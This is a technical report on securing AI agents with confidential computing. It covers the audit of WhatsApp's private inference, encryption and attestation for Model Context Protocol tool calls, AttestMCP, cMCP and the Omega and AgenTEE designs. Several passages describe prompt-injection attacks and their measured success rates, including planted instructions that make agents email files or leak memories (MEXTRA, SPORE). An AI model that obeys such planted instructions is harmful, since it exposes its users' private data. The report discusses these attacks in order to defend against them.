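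This deters an engineer only if somebody is likely to examine the evidence. When a release contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep secret temporarily, Meta may withhold the binary, typically for up to 90 days. System images expire after a few weeks, so such an image could go into service and expire before any outsider saw it. Hess and colleagues recommended that an independent reviewer check these releases and publish the result. Meta publishes only the hashes of its models and system prompts.

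The log is also weaker than it could be, because Cloudflare keeps it as a plain series of signed entries. Many public logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which every new state of the log depends on all the earlier entries, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. Without one, Cloudflare could show a researcher one hash for an entry and show a later visitor a different one, and the two would find out only by comparing their copies entry by entry. The auditors suggested including the previous entry's hash in each new one. They rated the issue as only informational, because Cloudflare and Meta would have to conspire to exploit it. In October 2026 Meta still described the log as a simple one without a Merkle tree.

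### Approved measurements on compromised machines

Four of the eight high-severity findings concern attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) draws a lesson from each.

Each confidential VM needs some settings from its host, which it read from a virtual disk after the processor had taken the measurement. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start, and some of these can make a program load extra code. An engineer with access to the host could have used one to run code inside the enclave that copied every message to a log, and phones would still have received an approved measurement. An enclave has to treat anything it loads without measuring as hostile, so Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters drawn from letters, digits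 and a few harmless symbols.

The second finding was another violation of the same rule. When a virtual machine starts, the hypervisor gives it tables that describe the available hardware. These tables can contain small programs that read and write memory, and the operating system runs them as it sets up each device. Meta's measurement didn't cover the tables. Hess and colleagues added a table for an invented device and used it to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. An attacker could have read messages or encryption keys in the same way. Meta fixed this by replacing the startup software with a version that compares the tables with an expected hash, and the measurement covers that hash.

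In both cases the attestation would have been accurate, since the processor had loaded exactly the software that Meta published. An attestation proves only that the measured bytes were loaded. Here those bytes weren't safe, because the published software took instructions from the host, and the measurement left out data that affected what the machine did. Finding these flaws took specialists who had the source code and machines to experiment on.

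The other two findings concern whether the attestation report was accurate and current. AMD fixes flaws in its security firmware by releasing new versions, each with a patch level. The firmware writes its patch level into the report, and WhatsApp checked that number. But an attacker who had taken over an old, vulnerable version could have made it write any number.

AMD's certificates are better evidence of the firmware's patch level than the level the firmware itself reports. The key that signs the report depends on the patch level. Firmware can derive the keys for its own level and for lower ones, but not for higher ones, and AMD's certificate for each key gives the level. If old firmware reports a newer level, it must still sign with an old key, so the level in the certificate won't match the level in the report. WhatsApp now compares the two and requires minimum levels that Meta builds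 into the app.

The fourth problem was that phones accepted old attestations. The attestation report covered the server's key but no random number from the phone, so a server could reuse one report for any number of connections. In the auditors' example, Meta engineers buy an AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp image on it and extract the attested private key by tampering with the memory. Such attacks are unreliable, but the engineers can keep trying in private and need to succeed only once. They then install an ordinary computer in Meta's network that presents the saved report and records the messages, much like the relay described in the previous section.

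A client has to check that an attestation is fresh as well as genuine. Meta now includes in each report the random number the phone sends when it opens a TLS connection. The server creates a new key and a new report for each connection, so an attacker can no longer keep using one stolen key. However, in October 2026 Meta still described putting the attestation inside the server's certificate, a type of design that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found vulnerable to relay attacks. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the TLS handshake.

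### What Meta left open

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. Two of the partly fixed issues are high severity, and both limit how much an outsider can verify.

The auditors found that the attestation didn't show whether the AMD chip belonged to Meta. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some AMD chips, the keys are available online, and AMD still issues certificates for those chips. Someone inside Meta's network could have used such a key to sign a false attestation report that phones would accept. Meta now records each machine's identity when it first enrolls the machine, and publishes a hash of each chip's certificate in the log, so an auditor could spot a chip whose key is known to be compromised. But outsiders can't tell whether a listed chip is in a Meta data center, or whether somebody extracted its key before Meta enrolled it. Meta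 says a future version will prove this cryptographically.

Nobody outside Meta can rebuild the published images from source code and confirm that they match. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could change the startup program to compare only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for the engineer to find a matching malicious file by trial and error. The altered program would behave normally in every ordinary test, and a reviewer would have to find one tiny change in a complete operating system. Meta now builds the images automatically from recorded sources, which makes it harder for a single engineer to hide such a change from colleagues, but outsiders still have to trust Meta's build process.

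Apart from the structure of the log, these are the issues that Meta left unresolved:

| Issue | Severity | What could happen | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region and timing of requests | Informational | Staff who control routing and can read logs could narrow down whose request went where | Plans to change how phones fetch and use tokens |
| Usage data about identified users | Informational | The data could help with the same matching | Has seen no evidence that its logs allow this |
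| Logging on the phone | Low | Tokens and some error responses from the enclave could end up in Meta's logs | Relies on code review and on collecting little data |
| Encryption that a quantum computer could break | Informational | Someone could record traffic now and decrypt it years later | Is working on resistant encryption |
| Length of responses | Low | A model trained to answer certain keywords at great length would reveal which requests contained them | Considers the leak minimal and the attack sophisticated |
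| File names missing from the hashes of private files | Low | An engineer could rename files so that the enclave uses one in place of another | Says private files can't run code |
| Memory access while splitting text into tokens | Informational | The host might work out the text of the messages | Will follow the research |

The last issue may deserve more attention than its rating suggests, because it concerns the messages themselves. The software turns text into tokens by looking up each piece in a table, at a location that depends on the text. The host can't read the enclave's memory, but it can run the virtual machine one instruction at a time and observe which parts of the processor's cache the virtual machine uses. The table's layout doesn't depend on a secret, which makes it easier to match locations to tokens. The auditors didn't attempt the attack, and they note that it might slow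 the machine noticeably. They suggest that phones could split the text into tokens themselves.

When a question needs current information from the web, the model writes a search query and sends it out of the enclave in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

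The white paper's list of threats nevertheless rules out leaks through prompt injection because features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. That can't be true when web search is on, and the same paper gives prompt injection as one reason for limiting searches to five queries. Up to 500 characters can leave the enclave for each prompt, enough to reveal the names of both companies in a secret merger and the price.

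## Encrypting and attesting tool calls in the Model Context Protocol

WhatsApp's model only occasionally sends out web searches, which Meta limits in length, but an agent calls outside services constantly, usually through MCP. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The latest version is dated July 28, 2026, and WorkOS (2026), a maker of login software, still described it as current in September. MCP has no message encryption or attestation of its own, so the underlying connection or add-ons must provide both.

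### One call to the deal register

The law firm's agent has to find out which agreements the target company has already signed. Suppose the buyer is called Northgate, the target is called Ellery, and the deal register offers a tool called find_agreements. The model chooses the tool and writes the arguments, and the model client turns them into a web request. The table follows the message formats in two parts of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026) and *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers web connections.

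| Part | Field | Content in this example | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request header | Authorization | The firm's access token | Yes, since anyone who copies it can query the register as the firm |
| Request header | Mcp-Method, Mcp-Name | tools/call, find_agreements | Slightly |
| Request header | Mcp-Param-… | Any argument that the register has marked for copying | Depends on the argument |
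| Request body | id | 7 | No |
| Request body | params.name | find_agreements | Slightly |
| Request body | params.arguments | Northgate, Ellery | Yes, since the two names together reveal the merger |
| Request body | params._meta | Protocol version, the client's name and abilities, perhaps a tracing number | Slightly, since it can link one agent's calls |
| Result | resultType, isError | complete, false | No |
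| Result | content | The matching records as text | Yes |
| Result | structuredContent | The same records as data fields | Yes |
| Result | _meta | The register's name and version | No |

The July revision introduced the Mcp headers, which repeat parts of the body so that gateways and load balancers can route a request without parsing the body. A tool server can also mark individual arguments, which a conforming client must then copy into headers. The specification advises against marking passwords or personal data, but the register's operator decides what to mark. TLS hides headers from the network, but if the operator marked the company names, any gateway that decrypted the connection could record them in its ordinary web logs.

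### What the specification requires

MCP's rules for web connections require a tool server to check which website a browser request came from, and they recommend authentication. They don't mention TLS. The encryption rules are part of authorization, the process by which the firm lets its agent use the register. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires HTTPS, which is HTTP over TLS, for the server that issues access tokens. For other connections, it refers to the communication rules of OAuth 2.1, a framework for giving programs limited access to an account. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026), which contains those rules, was still a draft under revision in September.

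But the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization itself optional. Under these rules, a tool server that requires no token could run over unencrypted HTTP. A commercial deal register would surely use HTTPS and require a token, so the gap matters more for small and internal servers.

If a server does use authorization, the client must name the register's address when it requests a token. The register must reject tokens issued for any other service, and it must not pass the client's token on to a third party. A dishonest tool server therefore can't use the token it receives elsewhere. However, anyone who copies the token can use it to query the register until the token expires.

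The client recognizes the register by its web address and TLS certificate. The server itself supplies the name and version in each result, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns developers not to rely on them for security decisions. Clients must also distrust a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server. The protocol does not identify the code that the register runs.

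### Four ways to connect the client to the register

The simplest connection is TLS directly from the model client to the register. No intermediary sees the query, but the register's operator and its cloud host can read it.

A company with many agents often puts a gateway between them and their tools. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* lists some of the gateway's jobs, including limiting how many calls each agent makes, comparing tool descriptions with a saved copy and blocking suspicious responses. The gateway has to read a response to judge it, so TLS ends there and a new connection begins. If the gateway presents itself to the client as a tool server, it must not forward the client's token and needs its own tokens for the tools behind it. Someone who breaks into the gateway can then read the traffic and query every one of those tools.

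The client could instead encrypt the arguments with the register's key and leave only the headers readable. The gateway could still count and route calls, but it couldn't check their content. MCP defines no format for this, so the client and the register would both need extra software. The client would also have to get the key from somewhere other than the gateway, because a gateway that supplied the key could substitute its own and read everything, like the host in the relay attack on the Stanford protocol. Cullis, a project that builds a trust layer for agents, has a component that routes ciphertext it can't read. Its developers call it a research preview and tell users not to run real traffic on it yet.

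The strongest arrangement puts the client and the tool server in enclaves and has each check the other. The open-source project attestable-mcp-server supports this with Intel SGX. According to its listing at Archestra, the client checks the server through RA-TLS, which puts an attestation in the server's certificate, and the server can check the client the same way. With that second check, the register could release its records only to an approved client program.

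RA-TLS carries the risk of diverted connections described in the section on the Stanford protocol. The July revision of MCP also removed sessions, so any of the register's machines may answer any call (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The client therefore has to check each new connection, not just once at the start of a conversation.

The next table shows who can read the query or the records at each place, assuming the model runs on an ordinary, unprotected service.

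| Place | TLS to the register | TLS to a gateway | Encrypted messages through a gateway | Attested enclaves at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network links | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Model client | The law firm and its cloud host | The law firm and its cloud host | The law firm and its cloud host | The law firm |
| Gateway | No gateway | The gateway's operator and host | The same two, but only the access token, tool name and copied arguments | No gateway |
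| Tool server | The register's operator and host | The register's operator and host | The register's operator and host | The register's operator, as far as the approved code allows |
| Logs | Readers of the client's and register's logs | Readers of the client's, gateway's and register's logs | Readers of the client's and register's logs | Readers of whatever the approved code writes |
| Inference machine and model | The model provider and its host | The model provider and its host | The model provider and its host | The model provider and its host |

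### Every result goes to the model

The last row is the same in every column because a tool connection ends at the client. The client decrypts the register's answer, adds it to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model over a separate connection. So if the firm attests both ends of the tool connection but uses an unprotected model, the model's provider and host can read every record the register returns. They can also read the query before it reaches the register, because the model writes it.

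Protecting the tool connection still hides the merger from the register's cloud host and gateways. But a firm that can protect only one side should protect the model, because it receives the contract, every query and every result.

The client adds the access token to the request, so the token usually stays out of the model's context. But some servers need to remember something between calls, such as a saved search. Since MCP no longer has sessions, the specification suggests that such a server return an identifier, which the model repeats in its next call. If the server uses no authorization, the identifier is the only credential, and anyone who can read the model's context can use it. The specification recommends making these identifiers hard to guess and letting them expire.

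A record that arrives over an attested connection can still leave over an unprotected one. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP's security, points out that many implementations keep data and instructions in one context without strong isolation. The model might read about Ellery's exclusivity agreement in the register's response and then put the details into a query for an ordinary web search tool.

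### AttestMCP: certificates without enclaves

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes an extension called AttestMCP, which uses signed certificates rather than hardware attestation. An authority, such as the company that makes the model client, signs a certificate that lists a server's name and the kinds of functions it may offer. Before signing, the authority checks that the applicant controls a web domain or an account at a software registry. Each message carries a timestamp, a random number and a code that shows nobody has altered it. The client rejects any message that is more than 30 seconds old or reuses a random number.

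The certificate is a signed claim about who publishes the server. It would assure the law firm that it had reached the register company, but it wouldn't identify the running program or prevent the machine's owner from accessing that program's memory. AttestMCP also adds no encryption, so it changes nothing in the table above. Forough and colleagues nevertheless analyze it in their survey of confidential computing defenses.

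Better identification would still help, because many people install tool servers carelessly. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of 127 installation guides told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

AttestMCP is mainly a defense against malicious servers and prompt injection. Maloyan and Namiot tested it on 847 attack scenarios, most of which they adapted from two existing test sets. They used five tool servers and three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), and ran the attacks on agents that called tools directly, agents that used MCP, and agents that used MCP with AttestMCP.

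| Attack | Success without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts from a server that asks the client's model for text | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

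The certificates probably had little to do with the largest improvements. Maloyan and Namiot credit those to two other parts of the extension, a label that marks prompts coming from a server and a rule that the user must approve any flow of data from one server to another. In a separate test of isolation, asking for this approval reduced attacks across servers to 31.7%, and agents still completed 87.4% of their tasks. Banning these flows completely reduced attacks to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation. AttestMCP supposedly asks the user by default, yet its reported result is the same as the one for the complete ban. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain why, so the protection may reduce the agents' usefulness more than they suggest.

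They also assumed that users read every approval request carefully, though they acknowledge that real users may click "Allow" out of habit. They didn't test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to get around it. The models are also two years old, so the 12.4% is weak evidence of how well the extension would protect a current agent.

AttestMCP adds little delay. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate, while a model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

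MCP has also changed since the tests. The July revision removed the opening exchange in which servers declared their capabilities, so AttestMCP's certificates would need a new place in the protocol. The revision also deprecated sampling, the feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. The attack that succeeded most often depends on sampling, so it will stop working once clients drop the feature.

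### cMCP: a gateway inside an enclave

Converge Digest reported that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, had introduced a product called Confidential MCP. An open-source version, AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), appeared as a developer preview in June. It is a gateway that can run in a confidential VM and check each tool call against the customer's rules.

When cMCP starts, it hashes its own code, the rules and the configuration, and includes the result in an attestation before it accepts any calls. If the customer changes the rules, cMCP produces a new attestation. The agent then sends its tool calls to the gateway, which allows each call, blocks it or redacts parts of it. For example, the law firm might allow only the register and two other tools, or have the gateway remove the buyer's name from every query.

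The gateway records each call, and its decision on that call, in a log where every entry depends on the previous one. At the end of a session it issues a receipt, called a TRACE Claim, signed with a key that never leaves the enclave. The receipt contains the names of the tools, a category for the data, each decision and a hash of the rules, but not the queries. The firm could give the receipt to the buyer, who would not have to rely on the firm's logs to check which calls the gateway had allowed.

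In the terms of the earlier table, cMCP is a gateway whose host can't read the traffic, though the gateway still handles the query in plaintext. Siddique (2026) writes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, an article for the industry foundation that hosts MCP, that only a signed record leaves the enclave. That can't be literally true, because an allowed query must also leave to reach the register, which AgenTrust describes as outside the enclave.

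A receipt covers only the calls that went through the gateway. If the agent can reach the internet some other way, it can call a tool without the log recording it. AgenTrust offers an experimental sandbox to prevent this, and the designs in the next section enforce such restrictions inside the agent's own machine. Siddique adds that attestation identifies the gateway's rules but doesn't prove that they are the right ones. The receipt should also show that the gateway enforced the rules, since cMCP has one mode that only logs violations and another that neither blocks nor logs them.

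Customers also have to check what hardware backs a receipt. cMCP can run on any computer in a software mode, where receipts are signed but not attested. It also accepts evidence from a TPM (a security chip or its virtual equivalent), which records hashes of the software a machine has started but doesn't hide memory from the host. By default, after a special check for Azure, cMCP looks for a TPM before AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX and uses the first one it finds. On other clouds, a confidential VM with a virtual TPM could therefore produce the weaker TPM evidence unless the operator chooses the hardware explicitly.

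AgenTrust's project page and Siddique's article describe the state of the software in mid-2026:

| Part of cMCP | State |
|---|---|
| Rule checks, chained log, signed receipts, program for checking receipts offline | Available in the preview |
| Checking AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX attestations | Available, and tested on a genuine report of each type |
| Checking TPM evidence | Available, but not yet tested in the same way |
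| Public log of receipts | In progress |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Planned |
| Proof of how AgenTrust built the gateway | Planned |
| Attestation of the tool server and its response | Planned for a second phase |

The preview isn't ready for work on a secret merger. AgenTrust warns that the software may change incompatibly before version 1.0. In version 0.3.0, the trial mode by default opened a gateway that required no password on every network interface of the user's machine. Version 0.4.0 won't start with that configuration. The last row of the table matters most for the law firm because the register's side of the call has no protection yet.

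### Tool identity and delegated authority

A tool server also needs to verify who is calling and on whose authority. Suppose the firm's agent passes the question about Ellery to a specialist agent at a research company, and that agent queries the register. The register should be able to check whether the firm authorized the query, which agents handled it and what code each ran. OAuth can establish that the firm gave permission, and attestation can identify the code on one machine, but no standard connects the two across the whole chain of agents.

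*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit, describes two problems that can arise when a firm's agent passes a query to a specialist agent. If the specialist agent reuses the firm's token, it gets all the rights of the firm's agent. If it has no token, nobody can trace the query back to the firm. An existing OAuth extension lets each agent exchange its token for a new one, which can carry narrower rights. The talk proposes requiring attestation for each exchange and tying the new token to a key inside the agent's enclave, so that a copied token would not work elsewhere.

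The talk's proposal is still a research problem. Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of agents as an open challenge and find no established framework that protects an agent end to end. Each attestation covers one machine at one moment, but the register would need current evidence about every machine that handled the query. According to the talk, the big clouds also use different attestation formats and have no common chain of trust.

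MCP's July revision improved only the OAuth side. Clients must now check the authorization server's name when a response includes it, and they may not reuse credentials with a different server. The Agentic AI Foundation says these changes make trust relationships explicit. The list of changes contains nothing on attestation. The US National Security Agency published advice on MCP in May, which according to the talk calls for cryptographic agent identities and verifiable logs but not hardware-based proof.

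Other 2026 proposals cover parts of the problem:

- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, adds cryptographic passports for agents, signed messages, signed tool descriptions and protection against replayed messages. These establish who sent a message and whether anyone changed it, rather than what code the sender runs. The IETF listed Sharif's March version as an individual submission, which means that no IETF group had adopted it.
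- Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, wanted an agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive safely. The extension has the client decide which servers to admit and which of their tools the agent may use.
- agentrust-io's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) defines the receipts that cMCP issues. It builds on existing formats for workload identity and attestation results, and its developers plan to submit it to a standards body.

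TRACE comes closest to linking a tool call to an attestation, but so far it covers only the gateway. Siddique expects the authority that vouches for receipts to be a commercial business, and admits this could restore some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to avoid.

### False records and indiscreet operators

Suppose the register company does everything right. It runs published code in an enclave, and the client checks the measurement before each connection.

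The answer can still be false, because the program returns whatever is in the database. A clerk may have entered the wrong date for Ellery's exclusivity agreement, or nobody may have entered the agreement at all. An employee could maliciously delete the record through the normal editing screen, and the measurement wouldn't change. Attestation would reveal a modified program, but here the program is working correctly on bad data. A signature on the response, which cMCP's developers hope to add, would give the firm evidence of what the register returned. The lawyer would still have to check an important answer against the signed agreement.

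The same applies to text planted in a record to manipulate the model. The talk's appendix states that attestation doesn't stop an attested agent from being tricked. This contradicts the talk's claim that attesting the whole path would have stopped an attack in which someone put instructions for a bank's agent in the memo of a one-cent transfer.

An enclave also doesn't guarantee that the register's operator will keep queries confidential. The approved program might record each query for billing, show staff which companies are attracting interest or forward part of the search to another supplier. As with the model provider's code, the firm would need someone it trusts to read the program and reject any version that stores queries or sends them elsewhere. Rameshan and Messmer (2026) of IBM expect agent builders to choose from a marketplace of independent tools, often from third-party vendors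 in the cloud. Reviewing every release of every such tool would be a lot of work for a law firm.

*Ciphertext-Based AI Inference Tool Design for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Li and Tu, 2026) proposes using homomorphic encryption to hide a tool's input from its operator, so that the operator need not be trusted. None of the four connections hides the input this way, but the design has the speed problems described earlier. The draft concerns tools that run AI models, rather than databases like the register.

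For now, the firm's better option is to send less information. The lawyer's question is about what Ellery has signed, so the client could search for Ellery alone and compare the results with Northgate's contract afterwards. The register's staff would see that a law firm was interested in Ellery, but they couldn't tell from the query who the buyer was. The model would still receive both names.

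## Running the whole agent inside confidential machines: Omega and AgenTEE

The law firm's model client holds in plaintext everything the agent works with, so it also needs an enclave if it runs in a cloud. The firm could give each agent its own confidential VM, but a large company may run thousands of agents and start them on demand. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that a confidential VM takes about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's SEV-SNP allows only about 500 of them per server.

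Omega runs many agents, along with their memory and the model they use, in a single confidential VM connected to an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The main example is a financial-compliance application with two agents. The analyst agent receives private employee data and transaction records and writes summaries. The retrieval agent looks for supporting records using the company's own services, an outside fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. The adversary is the cloud provider, but agents, models and tools are also untrusted until Omega has measured or authenticated them.

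### Three privilege levels in one machine

A confidential VM keeps the host out, but it doesn't by default protect the programs inside it from each other. AMD's chips can divide the VM into privilege levels, and the table that records who owns each page of memory also records what each level may do with that page.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Measures the software that loads after it and sets the other levels' memory permissions |
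| 1 | Platform and orchestrator | Control the GPU, storage and network, start agents and check their calls against the rules |
| 2 | Agents and the model service | Work on the tasks, without access to memory at levels 0 and 1 |

Each agent runs in a sandbox that Bodea and colleagues call a trustlet. It has its own memory but no direct access to the network or a disk, so it must go through the platform to reach anything outside. AMD provides only a few privilege levels, so all the agents share level 2. The platform keeps the retrieval agent out of the analyst's memory by controlling which addresses each can use.

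The model has its own sandbox. It receives prompts and returns answers through memory it shares with each agent, and the agents can't read its weights. Because the model runs inside the customer's confidential VM, its maker doesn't receive the prompts.

Bodea and colleagues built the platform on Linux and wrote the orchestrator in Python, so the trusted computing base is large. An attacker who exploited a bug in either could reach the data of every agent in the machine. If each agent had its own confidential VM, a bug in one VM would expose only that agent.

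### Attesting only what has changed

Users need to know which model, agent code and rules produced an answer. Hashing all of these for every request would be slow, because the model's weights alone take up many gigabytes. Omega therefore uses *differential attestation*, which reuses the hashes of components it has already measured and hashes only the new components.

The compliance department's software first sets up an encrypted connection to Omega, using an attested key exchange much like the Stanford protocol's. In Omega, the AMD chip's attestation also contains a hash of the GPU's attestation, which links the two.

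The chip measures only the trusted monitor. The monitor hashes the firmware and the platform as they load, and stops the machine from starting if the hashes differ from its reference values. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that cloud customers often get evidence about the hardware and the launch but little about the code that runs afterwards. Omega also gives the user the monitor's hashes of the firmware and the platform.

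When someone first uses the compliance application, Omega fetches the application's code, model and policy from a registry, hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory. For every request after that, it hashes only the input, the user's own rules and the result. It combines these hashes with the stored ones and a new random number from the user in the report it returns with the answer.

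| What Omega attests | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds | Once, before the user's first request |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | On first use |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | On first use |
| Input and result | About 0.2 seconds | Every request |

Without the stored hashes, each request would need more than 25 seconds of attestation.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They proved that if a user's checks succeed, then the result came from a genuine Omega machine with the right components, and a network attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestations are sound.

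The stored hashes describe each component only as it was when Omega loaded it. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured and don't try to defend against one that an attacker compromises later. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) raises a similar problem for remote tools, where an attestation from the start of a connection may be out of date by the time a call runs. It proposes requiring a recent attestation for each protected call.

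### A permitted call and a refused one

The company uses Omega's small policy language to write rules for what its agents may do. A rule can name the servers, functions and arguments that an agent may use, limit the number of calls, or require the user's approval. Omega translates the rules for Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking such rules, and runs them in the orchestrator, where the agents can't change them.

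Bodea and colleagues describe the compliance application without going through its individual calls. Suppose the fraud-scoring service offers a tool called score_transaction, and the company writes this rule for the retrieval agent:

allow_scoring :- endpointIs("fraud-scoring") ∧ functionIs("score_transaction") ∧ le(numCalls("score_transaction"), 50)

The rule allows up to 50 calls to that function on that server. The analyst asks the retrieval agent about a suspicious payment, and the model returns an MCP message that calls score_transaction. The agent hands the message to the orchestrator, which reads the server, the function and the number of earlier calls. All three satisfy the rule, so the platform sends the call and Omega logs both the call and the decision.

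Suppose the retrieval agent opens a record containing a planted instruction to email the employee's file to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and generates a call to send_email. Omega refuses any tool call that no rule allows, so it blocks the message, logs the refusal and returns an error to the agent. The model can then try to finish the original task another way.

Omega checks messages between agents in the same way. It applies no such rules to what an agent sends to the model, because Bodea and colleagues reason that agents act only through tools and other agents.

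The rule above doesn't restrict the arguments. An instruction in the planted text could make the model put the employee's salary into the scoring request, and Omega would send it. The company could prevent this by requiring the argument to match the format of a transaction number. That wouldn't work for the database of regulations if it accepts questions in ordinary language, because a pattern can't reliably detect a salary in a legal question. The operator of the scoring service also receives every permitted query, and attesting its server has the limits described in the previous section.

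### Memory and logs on a disk the host controls

An agent's working memory stays inside the confidential VM and lasts for one task. Anything the agent needs later goes into AgentStore, an encrypted log on the cloud provider's ordinary disks.

SEV-SNP prevents the host from restoring an old page of memory, but not an old copy of a disk. The analyst agent could lose its note that an employee is under investigation if the host restores a copy made before the note was saved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that an enclave's operator can use this kind of *rollback attack* to erase an agent's memory updates.

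AgentStore numbers each entry from a counter that only goes up, and checks the number when it reads the entry back. The counter must be stored where the host can't reset it. In ROTE, an earlier research system that Bodea and colleagues cite, enclaves on several machines maintain the counter jointly, so the host of one machine can't turn it back alone.

Protected storage doesn't stop an agent from revealing what it remembers. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes an attack called MEXTRA that extracted private interactions from two kinds of agent memory just by prompting the agent. Another attack, SPORE, used malicious tool responses to make an agent put a user's memories into the arguments of its next tool calls. Omega's rules might stop some of those calls, but arguments in ordinary language pose the same problem for them.

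Omega also logs when each agent starts and stops, its calls to the model, to tools and to other agents, and the policy decisions. Users get the relevant part of the log with each result, and the log's format makes later changes detectable. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a signed log is only as trustworthy as the software that wrote it, because a modified program could sign a false log. Omega's attestation addresses this by identifying the program that wrote the log.

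A compliance department could show such a log to a regulator, but Forough and colleagues found that neither the research nor the regulators' guidance specifies a standard set of evidence for this. A log also can't establish that an action was legitimate because, as *AI Identity* (2026) observes, an audit trail accurately records whatever an agent does.

### How Omega performed

Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with running each agent in its own container, ordinary VM or confidential VM. A container is a lightweight package that shares the server's operating system. It starts quickly but doesn't protect the agent from the host.

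| Test | Containers | Ordinary VMs | Confidential VMs | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | About 0.03 seconds | About 6.5 seconds | About 18 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |
| Delay before an agent starts work, median (simulated) | About 0.9 seconds | Not given | 1.8 seconds | Similar to containers |
| The same delay, 99th percentile (simulated) | About 1.7 seconds | Not given | 38.4 seconds | About 2 seconds |
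| Time to the model's first token | 20.4 milliseconds | 22.7 milliseconds | 31.8 milliseconds | 31.3 milliseconds |

The delays come from a simulation of 64 servers and 10,000 agents. It took the times of about a million requests from 12 hours of Microsoft Azure traffic and assigned the requests to agents at random. Each simulated server could keep 500 agents ready, and a request for any other agent had to wait for that agent to start. That wait explains most of the difference at the 99th percentile, so a company whose agents run all day would gain much less from Omega.

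Omega also saves memory because its agents share one operating system. In a test with idle agents, it used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential VMs.

The paper's introduction overstates two of the results. It claims that Omega reduces communication delays between agents by more than an order of magnitude, but in the tests, messages arrived 3 to 7 times faster, and up to 7.4 times faster along a chain of agents. It also claims that Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems, but on a test set of web tasks, Omega took 7% longer per step than ordinary VMs and 36% longer than containers, not counting hashing time. The 7% figure understates Omega's overhead, since the ordinary VMs' times include their slow start. Omega was 5 to 20% faster than separate confidential VMs.

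The most serious limitation is that the tested prototype lacked both the three privilege levels and the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between levels separately, at about 0.01 milliseconds, and estimated that all the switches would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. This is convincing evidence that switching would add little delay, but the tests can't show whether the design would keep agents and the orchestrator separate.

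Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on a modified version of MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use MCP. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without policies, depending on the type, and never succeeded with them. But they wrote the attacks themselves and wrote rules to match, such as a limit of one purchase for an attack that tries to make the agent buy two guitars. In one of the five categories, where planted text raised the amount of a money transfer, the defense was to ask the user to confirm. The results therefore show that Omega enforces the rules it is given, but a real company would have to think of the right rules before an attack.

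Stopping an attack also doesn't mean that the agent completes its task:

| Model | Correct tool calls, no attack | Under attack | Under attack, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The error messages helped the models recover, but the planted text stayed in their context and often kept them from making the right call. These models date from 2025, and current ones might recover more often.

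Bodea and colleagues left impersonation attacks out of Omega's test on MCPSecBench because Omega's design is supposed to prevent them. The test therefore didn't measure how easily an attacker can impersonate a tool server without hardware attestation, although Forough and colleagues write in their survey that it showed this.

Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, side channels or denial of service.

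### AgenTEE: separate machines on the user's device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent and its model on the user's device, such as a phone, so no cloud company handles the prompts. It places the agent program, the model and each outside application in separate realms, the confidential VMs of Arm's CCA. For example, a travel company could supply a booking application and keep its access keys hidden from the agent's maker.

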